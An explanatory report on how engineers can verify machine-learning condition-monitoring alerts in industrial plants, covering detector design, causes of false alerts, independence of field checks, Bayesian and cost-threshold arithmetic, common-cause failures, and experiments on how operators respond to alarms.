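# Checking machine-learning alerts against independent sensors and human observation in industry

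## What an industrial alert is and what it means to check one

Condition monitoring means measuring a machine while it runs to find a developing fault before it stops the machine or hurts someone. Power stations, refineries, waterworks and pipelines have long used fixed limits, so that an alarm sounds when, for example, a bearing passes a set temperature. Many operators now also run machine-learning models, which track dozens or hundreds of sensors together and flag readings that do not fit the machine's past behaviour. In this report, an "alert" is a model's output indicating that equipment or a process may be abnormal, while "alarm" refers only to warnings triggered by fixed limits.

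An alert often comes while every reading is still within its fixed limits. This early warning is the reason for having the model, but it can be hard to act on, because the machine appears to be running well and stopping it costs money. The person who receives the alert therefore needs a check, which is any step that tests whether the alert is true before or while someone acts on it. Many checks use a field reading, which is a measurement or observation made at the equipment by a person, a portable instrument or a local gauge. A check is independent if it does not share the causes of error that could have produced a false alert. Looking at the same sensor's reading on a different screen is a check, but not an independent one.

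### How a detector produces an alert

Most industrial detectors learn only from data from healthy machines. Machines rarely fail, and wear can take months or years to show, so plant records contain too few examples of faults to learn from (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*). The model instead learns what normal operation looks like, and the detector treats departures from it as suspect.

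*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps in general form. At each moment *t*, the model takes in recent sensor readings and computes ŷ, the values the sensors should show. Subtracting these from the actual readings *y* gives the residual, *r* = *y* − ŷ, one number for each sensor. A scoring rule reduces the residuals to a single score *s*, and the detector raises an alert when *s* exceeds a threshold τ. To compute ŷ, some models forecast the next reading from earlier ones. Others, called autoencoders, compress the current readings into a few numbers and rebuild the readings from them, which works well for data like the training data and, in theory, badly for anything else.

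*Condition monitoring and early diagnostics methodologies for hydropower plants* (Betti, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that takes in more than 600 signals from two Italian hydropower plants. The detector stores a grid of typical plant states and measures the distance *D* between the current state and that grid. It then calculates an index, 1 / (1 + |1 − *D*/*D*₀|), where *D*₀ is the average distance in the healthy training data. The index is close to 1 when the current state fits the grid about as well as the training data did, and it falls as the fit gets better or worse. Operators receive a warning when the index, smoothed over twelve hours, drops more than three standard deviations below its training average.

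The threshold of three is a choice, since nothing in the physics of a turbine fixes it, and other developers choose differently. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, so about 5% of the healthy training data lies above it by construction. With one score an hour, such a detector would raise roughly one alert a day on a machine that had not changed. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) at Idaho National Laboratory set theirs higher. They used data from the cooling-water pumps of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey and put their autoencoder's threshold at the largest error in the healthy data. With that threshold, the autoencoder detected fouling by river debris with moderate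 success but missed every instance of a fault in a pump's diffuser.

An alert means that current readings differ from the training data by more than a threshold someone chose. Inferring from an alert that the machine is broken is often wrong.

### What else can cause an alert

Betti and colleagues published the plant operators' feedback on all 22 warnings from their detector. The operators attributed five warnings to weather, two to ongoing maintenance, two to poor data, two to a faulty sensor and one to an anomaly in a monitoring system. They dismissed three as not relevant and were still investigating the other seven. No entry names a broken machine part. The sample is small, the feedback is terse, and some of the seven open cases may have been real faults, but the list gives a fair idea of how many different things besides machine faults can trigger this kind of detector.

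A drifting sensor is the simplest case. As its calibration slips, its readings move away from the value the model still predicts, and the residual grows as it would if the machine were heating up.

Changes in how the plant runs have the same effect. Most of a machine's record covers a few steady states, and little of it covers start-up, shutdown and unusual manoeuvres. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) point out in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* that an autoencoder can therefore raise alerts on states that are rare but valid. Jensen and colleagues call the errors from changed operating conditions potentially "indistinguishable from genuine faults". At Salem, switching a pump off can look like degradation, so Walker and colleagues connected the plant's operating log, which is about the easiest thing to check, to the sensor trends in their software.

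Maintenance changes a machine's normal behaviour. *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) gives the examples of an oil refill and a replaced component, after which no training data yet exist for the new behaviour. An alert just after a repair may therefore reflect only this change, but it may also reflect a badly fitted part, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it automatically.

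There is also model drift, the slow loss of accuracy as the plant moves away from the data on which the model learned. Shi and colleagues measured this on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They set a threshold that only 1% of normal training data exceeded. On later data from the same testbed, between 78% and 80% of normal readings exceeded it for four of the five detectors they tried, and 1.3% did for the fifth. The recordings are meant for testing the detection of cyberattacks, not worn machinery, but these percentages cover only normal operation. The researchers do not claim to know what physically changed.

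*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions when the operating regime changes, retraining on the new normal and then resuming, because false alerts otherwise persist. However, the model issues no alerts during the suspension, and if a fault is already present when retraining starts, the model may learn it as normal. Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they updated the definition of normal for the one detector that had been stable on SWaT. Its ability to rank attack moments above normal ones fell from 0.887 to about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

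Training data can also contain old faults from the start. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of wind turbines, reports that researchers widely acknowledge the difficulty of isolating truly normal data but rarely resolve it. Betti and colleagues had this problem with a transformer at one of their plants. After the detector gave a warning in early June 2018, operators recalled similar past episodes that nobody had labelled as faults. When the team removed those episodes from the training data and recomputed the index, it showed the trouble starting a month earlier.

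Detectors also miss faults, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a machine is healthy. Apartsin and Aperstein describe states in which every sensor reads within its normal range and the autoencoder reconstructs the readings accurately, even though that combination of readings would hardly ever occur in normal operation. On the hardest cases in three test datasets, two well-known detectors that work by reconstruction scored between 0.30 and 0.48 on the same coin-toss scale.

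### An example: the cooling-water pump

One example is a large vertical pump that draws river water to cool a power station's condenser. Its sensors are those that Walker and colleagues list for the Salem pumps: the temperatures of the motor's two bearings, the motor's axial vibration, current and winding temperature, and the difference in water temperature across the condenser. The figures here are invented. The model calculates that the inboard bearing, at the pump end of the motor, should be at 41 °C under the present load, but the sensor reads 52 °C. No alarm has sounded because the fixed alarm limit is far higher, but the engineer's screen shows the alert "inboard bearing, probable wear".

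The engineer's quickest option is to check a second installed sensor, which the plant may already have. Betti and colleagues found many sensors in their hydropower plants that measured the same quantity or closely related ones. But the model may already use the second sensor too. They confirmed the transformer warning with an installed gas monitor, yet their list of signals for the transformer also includes gas levels, so it is hard to tell whether that check was independent.

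A technician with a handheld thermometer or vibration meter takes longer but brings a separate instrument. *Hybrid Modeling of a Circulating Water Pump Motor* (Agarwal, Kovacevic and Harry, 2020) reports that the Salem plant already did such checks every three months, taking vibration readings at marked points on each motor. When the team installed wireless vibration sensors, they placed them as close as possible to those points and planned to compare the two sets of readings to confirm that the new sensors worked.

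Motor current provides another way to check an alert, because mechanical problems in a motor or pump can affect the current the motor draws. The model already has the current as an input, but a test instrument that records current and voltage at high frequency captures detail that an ordinary current reading lacks.

And a person can listen and look. Low oil, clogged screens and poor ventilation are all on the list of faults at Salem between 2009 and 2020, and someone standing beside the pump has a reasonable chance of noticing each of them. (The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, likewise counts human senses among the "alternative sensors" for validating a model's output.)

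All of these depend on where the measurement is taken. In a vertical pump, a good reading from the top of the motor may give little information about what is happening several metres below. The bottom of the pump is under water, where nobody can reach it with a meter, so the sealed sensors described in *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) are mounted at the impeller, the rotating part that moves the liquid.

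### Three questions that a check can settle

Confirming an alert involves three questions: whether the reading is accurate, whether the equipment is abnormal, and whether the model's diagnosis is right. A check can answer one of these without answering the others.

Betti and colleagues describe an alert caused by a faulty sensor. In October 2018 their detector flagged a temperature reading in the alternator of a 250 MW unit that was higher than usual and higher than the readings from similar sensors nearby. Operators checked the sensor, found that it was faulty and restored it. The alternator was not overheating, so the alert was false as a report of a hot machine. The operators still rated it as serious because the unit could have stopped if the measurement had got worse, and Betti and colleagues estimated the savings at between €25,000 and €100,000. Anyone who finds a faulty sensor should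 record it as a sensor fault and not just close the alert.

An accurate reading can come from equipment that is working normally. If a handheld thermometer confirms a sensor's reading of 52 °C on a pump bearing, the engineer knows that the bearing is warm, but a hot day or an unusual load might explain it. To decide whether the pump is abnormal, someone has to compare it with a normal pump under the same conditions, and the best comparison is often an identical pump beside it.

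The diagnosis is the hardest part to confirm. Agarwal and colleagues list imbalance, looseness, misalignment and bearing wear as problems that vibration measurements can reveal, so a rise in vibration fits at least four faults with different repairs. Models can also disagree about the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues had three models vote on four test cases from Salem. In one case, the true cause was fouling, but two models got it wrong and outvoted the one that was right. The most useful evidence for settling that disagreement was the inlet pressure, which fouling typically raises. Staff at Salem measured it by hand because no online sensor recorded it, so the models never received it.

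Sometimes a check rules out every machine fault on the list. Modern Pumping Today, a trade magazine, describes a team that recorded the motor current and voltage on two underperforming service-water pumps. They found no bearing trouble, misalignment or imbalance, and the motor was electrically sound. But the current pulsed about ten times a second, and the team concluded that turbulent flow in the system was to blame, which new bearings would not have fixed.

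For the example pump, the findings might combine like this:

| What the technician finds | Is the reading true? | Is the pump abnormal? | Is the bearing worn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld thermometer gives 41 °C | No | No sign of it | The alert is no longer evidence for it |
| 52 °C, and the identical pump alongside is also at 52 °C | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| 52 °C, the pump alongside is at 41 °C, the oil is low and vibration is normal | Yes | Yes | Not shown, since low oil could explain the heat |
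| 52 °C, and vibration has the pattern of a damaged bearing | Yes | Yes | Probably |

### The basic rates

Five quantities describe how well a detector or a check works, since a technician with a meter can also miss a fault or report one that is not there.

- The hit rate is the share of real faults that the model or the check detects.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that it wrongly flags.
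- The base rate is how often the fault occurs in the population of machines under watch.
- The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the probability that a fault is present, given an alert.
- The negative predictive value, or NPV, is the probability that no fault is present, given no alert.

Developers usually report measures such as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but an engineer responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that the alert is correct. The PPV depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the fault is. At Salem, fouling was among the most common problems, while some other faults occurred once in about eleven years of data. If a model had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate for both, its fouling alerts would be far more likely to be correct.

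A hit rate or false-alert rate also means little unless the developer says what was counted. Shi and colleagues counted moments in time, so their 80% does not mean that 80% of separate alerts were false; one long departure from normal can fill thousands of moments and reach the operator as a single alert. Researchers often credit a detector with a whole fault episode if its score crosses the threshold at any moment within it. Apartsin and Aperstein cite work in which random scores beat every published model when judged this way.

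### Alerts that advise and trips that act

Everything so far applies to advisory alerts, which leave the decision to a person. Many machines also have protection systems that act by themselves. Betti and colleagues note that, for a long time, condition monitoring in hydropower often meant a system that shut the plant down when a single signal, such as a bearing's temperature or vibration, passed a set limit. This kind of automatic shutdown is called a trip.

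A trip must not wait for a check. Beyond the trip limit, damage or injury may occur before anyone can reach the machine, so requiring someone to confirm the reading first would remove the protection when it is needed. A bad sensor does sometimes cause a trip, as might have happened with the alternator at the Italian plant. Staff should find and repair the faulty sensor before it causes a trip or, failing that, before restarting the machine. If the example pump reaches its trip limit while the technician is on the way with the thermometer, the pump stops, and staff then use the technician's readings to help decide whether it is safe to restart.

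## When a check is worth making: probability, independence and delay

An engineer who receives an advisory alert can act on it, ignore it or check it first. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes the same three options and notes that checking takes time the operator needs for other work. The best choice depends on how likely the alert is to be true and how serious a mistake would be. For a machine like the example pump, simple arithmetic is enough to compare the three.

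### How likely an alert is to be true

Suppose a company runs 100 pumps like the one in the example, and its model gives one verdict on each pump each week. Over 200 weeks, it gives 20,000 verdicts. A bearing is worn in 100 of those pump-weeks, so the base rate is 0.5%. The model has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. (These figures are invented, as are the costs further on.) The model therefore raises 90 alerts on worn bearings and 995 on healthy ones (5% of 19,900). Only 90 of the 1,085 alerts are true, so the PPV is about 8%.

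With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the same steps give a general formula:

PPV = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to an alert. The PPV is low here because there are 199 healthy pump-weeks for every faulty one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alerts than true ones. The PPV is also low for collision warnings in cars. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that few warnings will be true, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate, because collisions are rare.

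The pump model's PPV can look much better on test data with a larger share of faults. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists public industrial datasets in which the share of faulty examples runs from 1%, for hard drives, to 30%, for a plant fault-detection set. The same pump model would have a PPV of 15% at a base rate of 1% and 89% at 30%. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of its language-model assistant, and warns that the figure would rise if the assistant spent longer watching healthy machines.

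When faults are rare, the NPV is high even for a poor detector. In the pump example it is 99.95%, but the bearings were healthy in 99.5% of pump-weeks, so an engineer without a model would have been right 99.5% of the time by always saying "no fault".

A single PPV for the whole system also hides differences between alerts. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared a simulated alarm system that gave one kind of alert with one that graded the same alerts into three levels. The ungraded alerts had a PPV of 0.43, while the three levels had PPVs of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.18. If a model provides a score, an engineer should use the PPV for alerts with similar scores, provided the plant has enough records to estimate it.

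### What an independent check adds

The effect of a second indication is easiest to calculate in odds. The odds of a fault are its probability divided by the probability of no fault, so before the alert they are 1 to 199. An alert multiplies the odds by *h*/*f*, which is 0.9/0.05, or 18. The odds are then 18 to 199, which is the 8% probability already calculated.

Suppose a technician then checks the bearing, and the check has the same two rates as the model. A positive result multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability of wear to about 62%. A negative result multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), roughly a tenth, and lowers the probability to about 1%. Two positive results can therefore make a fault more likely than not, even if neither would justify much confidence alone.

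This calculation assumes that the check is independent. In terms of probability, when the bearing is healthy, the check must have the same 5% chance of being wrong whether or not the model is also wrong. If one drifting sensor feeds both, that assumption fails. Suppose 40% of the model's false alerts come from a sensor fault that the check shares. The check then confirms all 398 of those alerts, plus 5% of the other 597, and a positive result means much less:

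| Kind of check | True alerts it confirms (of 90) | False alerts it confirms (of 995) | Probability of wear after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | about 50 | 62% | 0.9% |
| Shares the cause of 40% of false alerts | 81 | about 428 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Rereads the same sensor | 90 | 995 | 8% | Never gives one |

When the same sensor fault can affect both the model and the check, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence, because the fault makes the check agree with the model. Disagreement is still strong evidence. An engineer whose check is only partly independent should therefore take a contradiction seriously and be careful with a confirmation.

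### Common causes

Reliability engineers have studied this problem for decades, mostly to find out whether backup equipment would fail together with the equipment it backs up. They call a single fault or condition that disables several components a common cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the root cause, which starts the failure, from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to it. For example, a calibration error is a root cause, and having the same technician calibrate every level transmitter on a tank is a coupling factor, because all the transmitters may then be wrong together. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components by how likely they are to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a manufacturer, maintenance or an environment.

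For someone checking an alert, the main things that a model and a check can share are these:

| What they share | How both can be wrong | A check that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A second screen repeats the drifted value | A handheld instrument |
| Wiring or power | A loose wire or weak supply shifts several signals | A battery-powered meter or mechanical gauge |
| Calibration | Someone set both instruments with the same wrong reference | An instrument calibrated elsewhere |
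| Data path | A scaling or programming error changes the value on its way to the screen | A reading at the sensor itself |
| Physical location | Both instruments sit where cold, dirt or a blocked pipe affects them | A measurement at another point, or of another quantity |
| Manipulated data | An attacker replaces the readings that both use | A reading that never passes through the plant network |
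| A person who knows the model's answer | The person interprets an unclear sign as the expected fault | A written reading taken before the person sees the diagnosis |

Hauge and colleagues found most of the technical causes in real equipment when they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They looked for safety equipment whose failure had gone unnoticed until a test or a real demand. Five pressure transmitters gave wrong measurements after incorrect calibration, and three others, mounted near each other, had clogged tubing. Two level transmitters had wrong values in their data sheets. Nine more used a measuring principle that did not suit their application, so adding another of the same type would not have helped.

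In one case, the control-room readings from two pressure transmitters were both lower than the readings on the local gauges. Someone noticed this by chance, and the cause remained unknown. The two transmitters agreed with each other, so comparing them on a screen would not have revealed the discrepancy.

The study also estimated how often transmitters fail together, using β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The reviewers found 112 unnoticed dangerous failures among 1,746 process transmitters, and 32 belonged to common-cause events. They suggested a β of 15%, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. However, the estimate depends on the counting method. For level transmitters alone, three methods gave 13%, 18% and 24% from the same 54 failures. The results differed because one event accounted for nine of those failures. PDS Forum's *PDS Data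 Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values.

β does not measure the share of a model's false alerts that a check would repeat, and nobody should put it straight into the pump calculation. But it gives a sense of scale. If the check shared the cause of 6% of the false alerts, a positive result would raise the probability of wear to 43%, and if it shared 15%, to 30%. Both are a long way below the 62% from a fully independent check, so even modest sharing matters.

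Manipulated data is harder to catch by comparing sensors, because an attacker can change several at once. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), Benjamin Blakely of Argonne National Laboratory tested detectors on altered recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility. One attack, called a replay attack, replaces live readings with earlier ones. Another moves several temperature readings together so that the pattern across them stays plausible, and a third changes linked quantities together so that the physics still holds. An engineer comparing neighbouring sensors would probably find no mismatch, but a handheld thermometer with no connection to the network would still show the real temperature.

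The usual defence against common causes is diversity, or using different methods for the same job. Hauge and colleagues think it works well for level measurement, where changes in the liquid can upset one measuring principle, but see less benefit for pressure transmitters. They also warn that technicians get less practice with each device when a plant has many kinds. A vibration meter that nobody has used for a year may give a poor reading even if it is independent of the model.

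To be independent, a check also has to account for outside conditions that affect both instruments. A handheld thermometer shares no wiring or calibration with the model's sensor, but a hot day raises both readings, so the comparison with the identical pump is still needed.

### When a clean reading means little

A check that finds nothing is strong evidence against a fault only if the instrument could have detected the fault. Early faults are small, and the model may respond to changes that a handheld instrument cannot detect.

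*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. Assume that readings of a healthy machine scatter around the expected value with a standard deviation σ, that the fault shifts them by μ, and that a technician reports a fault when a reading is more than γ away from the expected value. Then

*f* = 2*Q*(γ/σ)

*h* = *Q*((γ − μ)/σ) + *Q*((γ + μ)/σ)

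where *Q*(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution lying more than *x* standard deviations above its mean. The hit rate therefore depends on the size of the fault compared with the scatter.

Suppose the technician's thermometer has a scatter of 2 °C. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the technician has to disregard any difference smaller than about 3.9 °C. Starting from the alert's 8%, a clean reading then has these effects:

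| True rise in bearing temperature | Chance that the thermometer detects it | Probability of wear after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 17% | 7.3% |
| 4 °C | 52% | 4.4% |
| 6 °C | 85% | 1.4% |
| 11 °C | Over 99% | Close to zero |

The 11 °C rise in the original example is easy to confirm or rule out. If the model had flagged a rise of only 2 °C, a normal reading would be little evidence against a fault, and a technician's report of "checked, no fault found" would falsely reassure the engineer.

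Averaging nine readings cuts random scatter to a third, which would raise the chance of detecting the 2 °C rise to 85%, but it does not correct a thermometer that always reads low. A vibration measurement or an oil sample may be a better choice, since either can show bearing damage before the damage produces much heat. Otherwise, the accurate log entry is that the check was inconclusive, with a date for the next one.

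Two coarse instruments can also both miss the same small fault. Independence therefore matters for misses as well as false alerts, and a second clean reading may add little to the first.

### Comparing the losses

An engineer deciding whether to ignore an alert, act on it or check it needs rough costs. Let *p* be the probability of a fault given the alert, which is the PPV. *L* is the loss if a real fault goes untreated, and *K* is the cost of needless action, such as stopping and opening a healthy pump. A check costs *c*, and *d* is the extra loss if a real fault gets worse during the check. From here on, *h* and *f* are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the check. These figures leave out the cost of a planned repair, so *L* and *d* cover only losses beyond it.

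The expected costs are:

- Ignoring the alert: *pL*
- Acting at once: (1 − *p*)*K*
- Checking first: *c* + *phd* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fK*

The cost of checking an alert has four terms. The company always pays for the check. If there is a fault and the check detects it, the company also pays for the delay. If the check misses the fault, the company suffers the full loss. If the check wrongly confirms a false alert, the company pays for stopping a healthy pump.

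Two versions of the pump differ in how fast the bearing fails. In both, a needless stop costs €20,000 and an independent check costs €300. In the slow-failure version, the bearing wears over weeks, an untreated fault costs €200,000 (*L*), and the delay adds €2,000 (*d*). In the fast-failure version, the bearing may seize and wreck the motor before the technician has finished, so *L* is €2 million and *d* is €400,000.

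| Choice | Slow failure | Fast failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | €16,600 | €165,900 |
| Act at once | €18,300 | €18,300 |
| Check first | €3,000 | €47,700 |

For both the slow and the fast failure, 92% of the alerts are false. Checking is still by far the cheapest choice for the slow failure. For the fast failure, the engineer should stop the pump at once and accept that most of the stops will be unnecessary.

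These costs also depend on how independent the check is. If 40% of the false alerts have a cause that also affects the check, checking the slow-failure pump costs about €10,000 instead of €3,000. Rereading the same sensor and then acting on it costs about €18,800, which is more than acting without any check.

### Two thresholds

If no check is available, acting on an alert is better than ignoring it when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, that is, when *p* is above *K*/(*K* + *L*). This threshold is 9.1% for the slow failure and just under 1% for the fast one. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives the same formula for computer security alerts.

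A check adds a range in between. Pauker and Kassirer worked this out for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. Setting the pump's costs equal in pairs gives the corresponding limits:

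Ignore below *p* = (*c* + *fK*) / (*h*(*L* − *d*) + *fK*)

Act at once above *p* = ((1 − *f*)*K* − *c*) / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*K*)

For the slow failure, the engineer should check whenever the probability is between about 0.7% and 46%. For the fast failure, the range is about 0.09% to 3.2%, and an alert at 8% is well above it.

The base rate of a rare fault is usually poorly known, so it helps that the first range is wide. If wear were five times rarer than assumed, the alert's PPV would be about 2%, and if it were four times more common, about 27%. Checking would be right in both cases. The base rate matters more for the fast failure, where the right response would be a check at a PPV of 2% and an immediate stop at 27%.

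The thresholds also help decide what to do after the check. For the slow failure, a positive result leaves the probability of wear at 62%, high enough to act without further tests. A clean result leaves it at 0.94%, slightly above the lower limit. A second check by a different method has an expected cost of about €1,500, compared with €1,900 for closing the alert, so by this arithmetic it is worth making. This small advantage disappears if the second check has much in common with the first.

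Acting on very weak evidence is expensive, but waiting for stronger evidence sometimes saves little. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) simulates a maintenance policy that replaces lamps once their calculated risk reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1%, needless replacements made up about 95% of the cost of replacements and downtime. Raising the threshold to 13% roughly halved the cost of needless replacements but reduced the total by only 7%, because other costs rose.

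Different equipment also needs different thresholds. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) calculates the expected cost of warning thresholds separately for each sensor on a bridge and finds that the best threshold varies between sensors. A plant that uses one threshold for all its alerts will probably check some machines too often and others too late.

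### Provisional action

For the fast-failure pump, delay accounts for about €29,900 of the €47,700 that checking costs. One way to reduce that is a provisional action, a reversible protective step such as lowering the pump's load while the technician is on the way. If the step stops the fault from getting worse, the delay term disappears. The expected cost becomes

*r* + *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fK*

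where *r* is the cost of the provisional action, which the company pays on every alert, true or false.

For the fast failure, this comes to €17,800 plus *r*, compared with €18,300 for stopping the pump at once. So lowering the load and then checking is better only if the lower load costs less than about €500. The margin is so small because the check misses one worn bearing in ten, which then goes back to full load and fails. These misses account for €16,600 of the remaining cost.

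If the check missed 1% of faults instead of 10%, the cost would fall to about €2,900 plus *r*, and the company could afford a fairly expensive reduction in load. Using two independent checks instead, and treating a positive result from either as a fault, would bring the cost to about €4,000 plus *r*. That assumes the two checks miss different faults, which is doubtful for an early fault too small for either instrument to detect. When an untreated fault would be this costly, the engineer should keep the provisional action in place after a clean reading until a better check is possible.

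Provisional action can also affect the check. A bearing runs cooler and vibrates differently under a lighter load, so a fault may be harder to detect. The technician should take a reading before the load changes, if that is safe, or the engineer should compare later readings with normal values for the lower load. Some faults keep growing even at low load, so reducing the load removes only part of the harm from delay.

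### Limits of the calculation

The formulas require a hit rate and a false-alarm rate from the plant itself, which are often unavailable. Blakely tested 11 detectors on the simulated process and on the real facility, altering the data the same way in both. With false positives limited to 0.1%, one family of detectors caught every instance of six of seven disturbances on the simulator. The detection rates did not carry over to the real facility, although detectors that ranked well on one tended to rank well on the other. A simulator can therefore help a plant choose a detector, but its rates should not go into the cost formula.

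Treating a check as a yes or no also discards information. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that when a test gives a number, the medical threshold model undervalues testing, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. The same applies to a thermometer. A bearing 10 °C too warm is stronger evidence of a fault than one 4 °C too warm, so a technician should report the number instead of just "positive".

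The calculation also covers only one decision at one moment, but in practice an alert may repeat every hour, and the engineer can wait and look again. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) uses a similar cost formula to compare detectors and says that real costs depend on when the first alarm comes and on whether repeated alarms add cost. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) models a machine that someone can run, diagnose or repair at each of several stages. In one of its examples, where failure was very costly and fairly likely, running the machine without a diagnosis was never the best choice in the early stages.

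The formulas compare average costs in money. If a failure could injure someone, an average is the wrong basis for the decision, and the protective limits should take priority.

### A recent test with robot monitors

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, applied this kind of calculation to a simulated robot arm in *RESCUE* (2026). A model controlled the arm from camera images and written instructions, while monitors watched it and raised an alarm when it seemed likely to fail at its task. The researchers asked whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening.

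Their central result is a break-even false-alarm rate, above which acting on every alarm costs more than it saves. For the pump, the equivalent follows from comparing the cost of acting on every alert with the cost of ignoring them all. With *h* and *f* again referring to the model, acting is cheaper when

*f* < [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × (*hL*/*K*)

The limit for the slow failure is 4.5%. The pump model's false-alarm rate is 5%, so acting at once was slightly worse than ignoring the alert. In the robot version, the benefit comes from stopping a failing attempt early, and a false alarm leads to a reset and another attempt.

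The researchers found that to break even, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would have to keep its false-alarm rate below 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and the timing of the false alarms. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had not moved noticeably for some time, caught 88% of one robot model's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. That left less time to save, so the break-even rate fell to 1.01%. The team had tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it reached 7.25% on new data.

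When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the monitors' disadvantage compared with never intervening shrank by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4. But the researchers could not show that any of the real monitors beat never intervening in their two main tests. On deliberately weakened robot models, which failed more often, one monitor did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations.

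The percentages should not be applied to industrial plants, because the researchers chose the costs and every failure in the simulations was an attempt that ran out of time. Nothing broke, so a failure did little harm, whereas a pump failure can cost many times as much as a needless stop. For the fast-failure pump, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 45%.

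## Experiments on how people check alerts

The cost formulas show when an engineer should check an alert, but they do not predict what a busy person will do. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from simulated control rooms and cockpits, where participants respond to an automatic signal while doing other work. The researchers call these signals alarms, although they are only advisory and the participant decides what to do.

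Much of this research concerns the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, after many false ones. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, in which people responded quickly when the PPV was 39% or higher but slowly when it was 25%. Industrial alerts can have a much lower PPV, such as the 8% in the pump example.

### A simulated chemical plant

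Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, who each played the operator of a chemical plant. At a control station, an automatic system judged the quality of each container of finished product and showed a green light for good or a red light, the alarm, for bad. The participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, the participant had to order chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the answer.

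The system had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 throughout. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for five groups of participants. The NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41 as that share rose.

A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5. Participants with more points received more money. They first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. The researchers then showed them the system's true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, so the participants knew the PPV better than most plant operators would.

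The experiments differed in whether participants could check an alarm and in how much other work they had:

| Check available | Other tasks | Participants | Usual response at PPV 0.1 | At PPV 0.5 | At PPV 0.7 | At PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 56 | Ignore | Act on some, ignore others | Act | Act |
| About 8 seconds | One | 80 | Check | Check | Check | Act without checking |
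| About 14 seconds | One | 60 | Check | Check | Check | Act without checking |
| Yes | Two | 60 | Ignore | Check | Act without checking | Act without checking |

### Without a way to check

When participants could not check, the best policy was to act on every alarm if the PPV was above 0.5 and ignore every alarm if it was below, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty.

When the alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 of the 21 participants acted on nearly every alarm. Of the 35 participants whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on all of them. By the second half of the session, the group whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 was acting on only about 16% of them.

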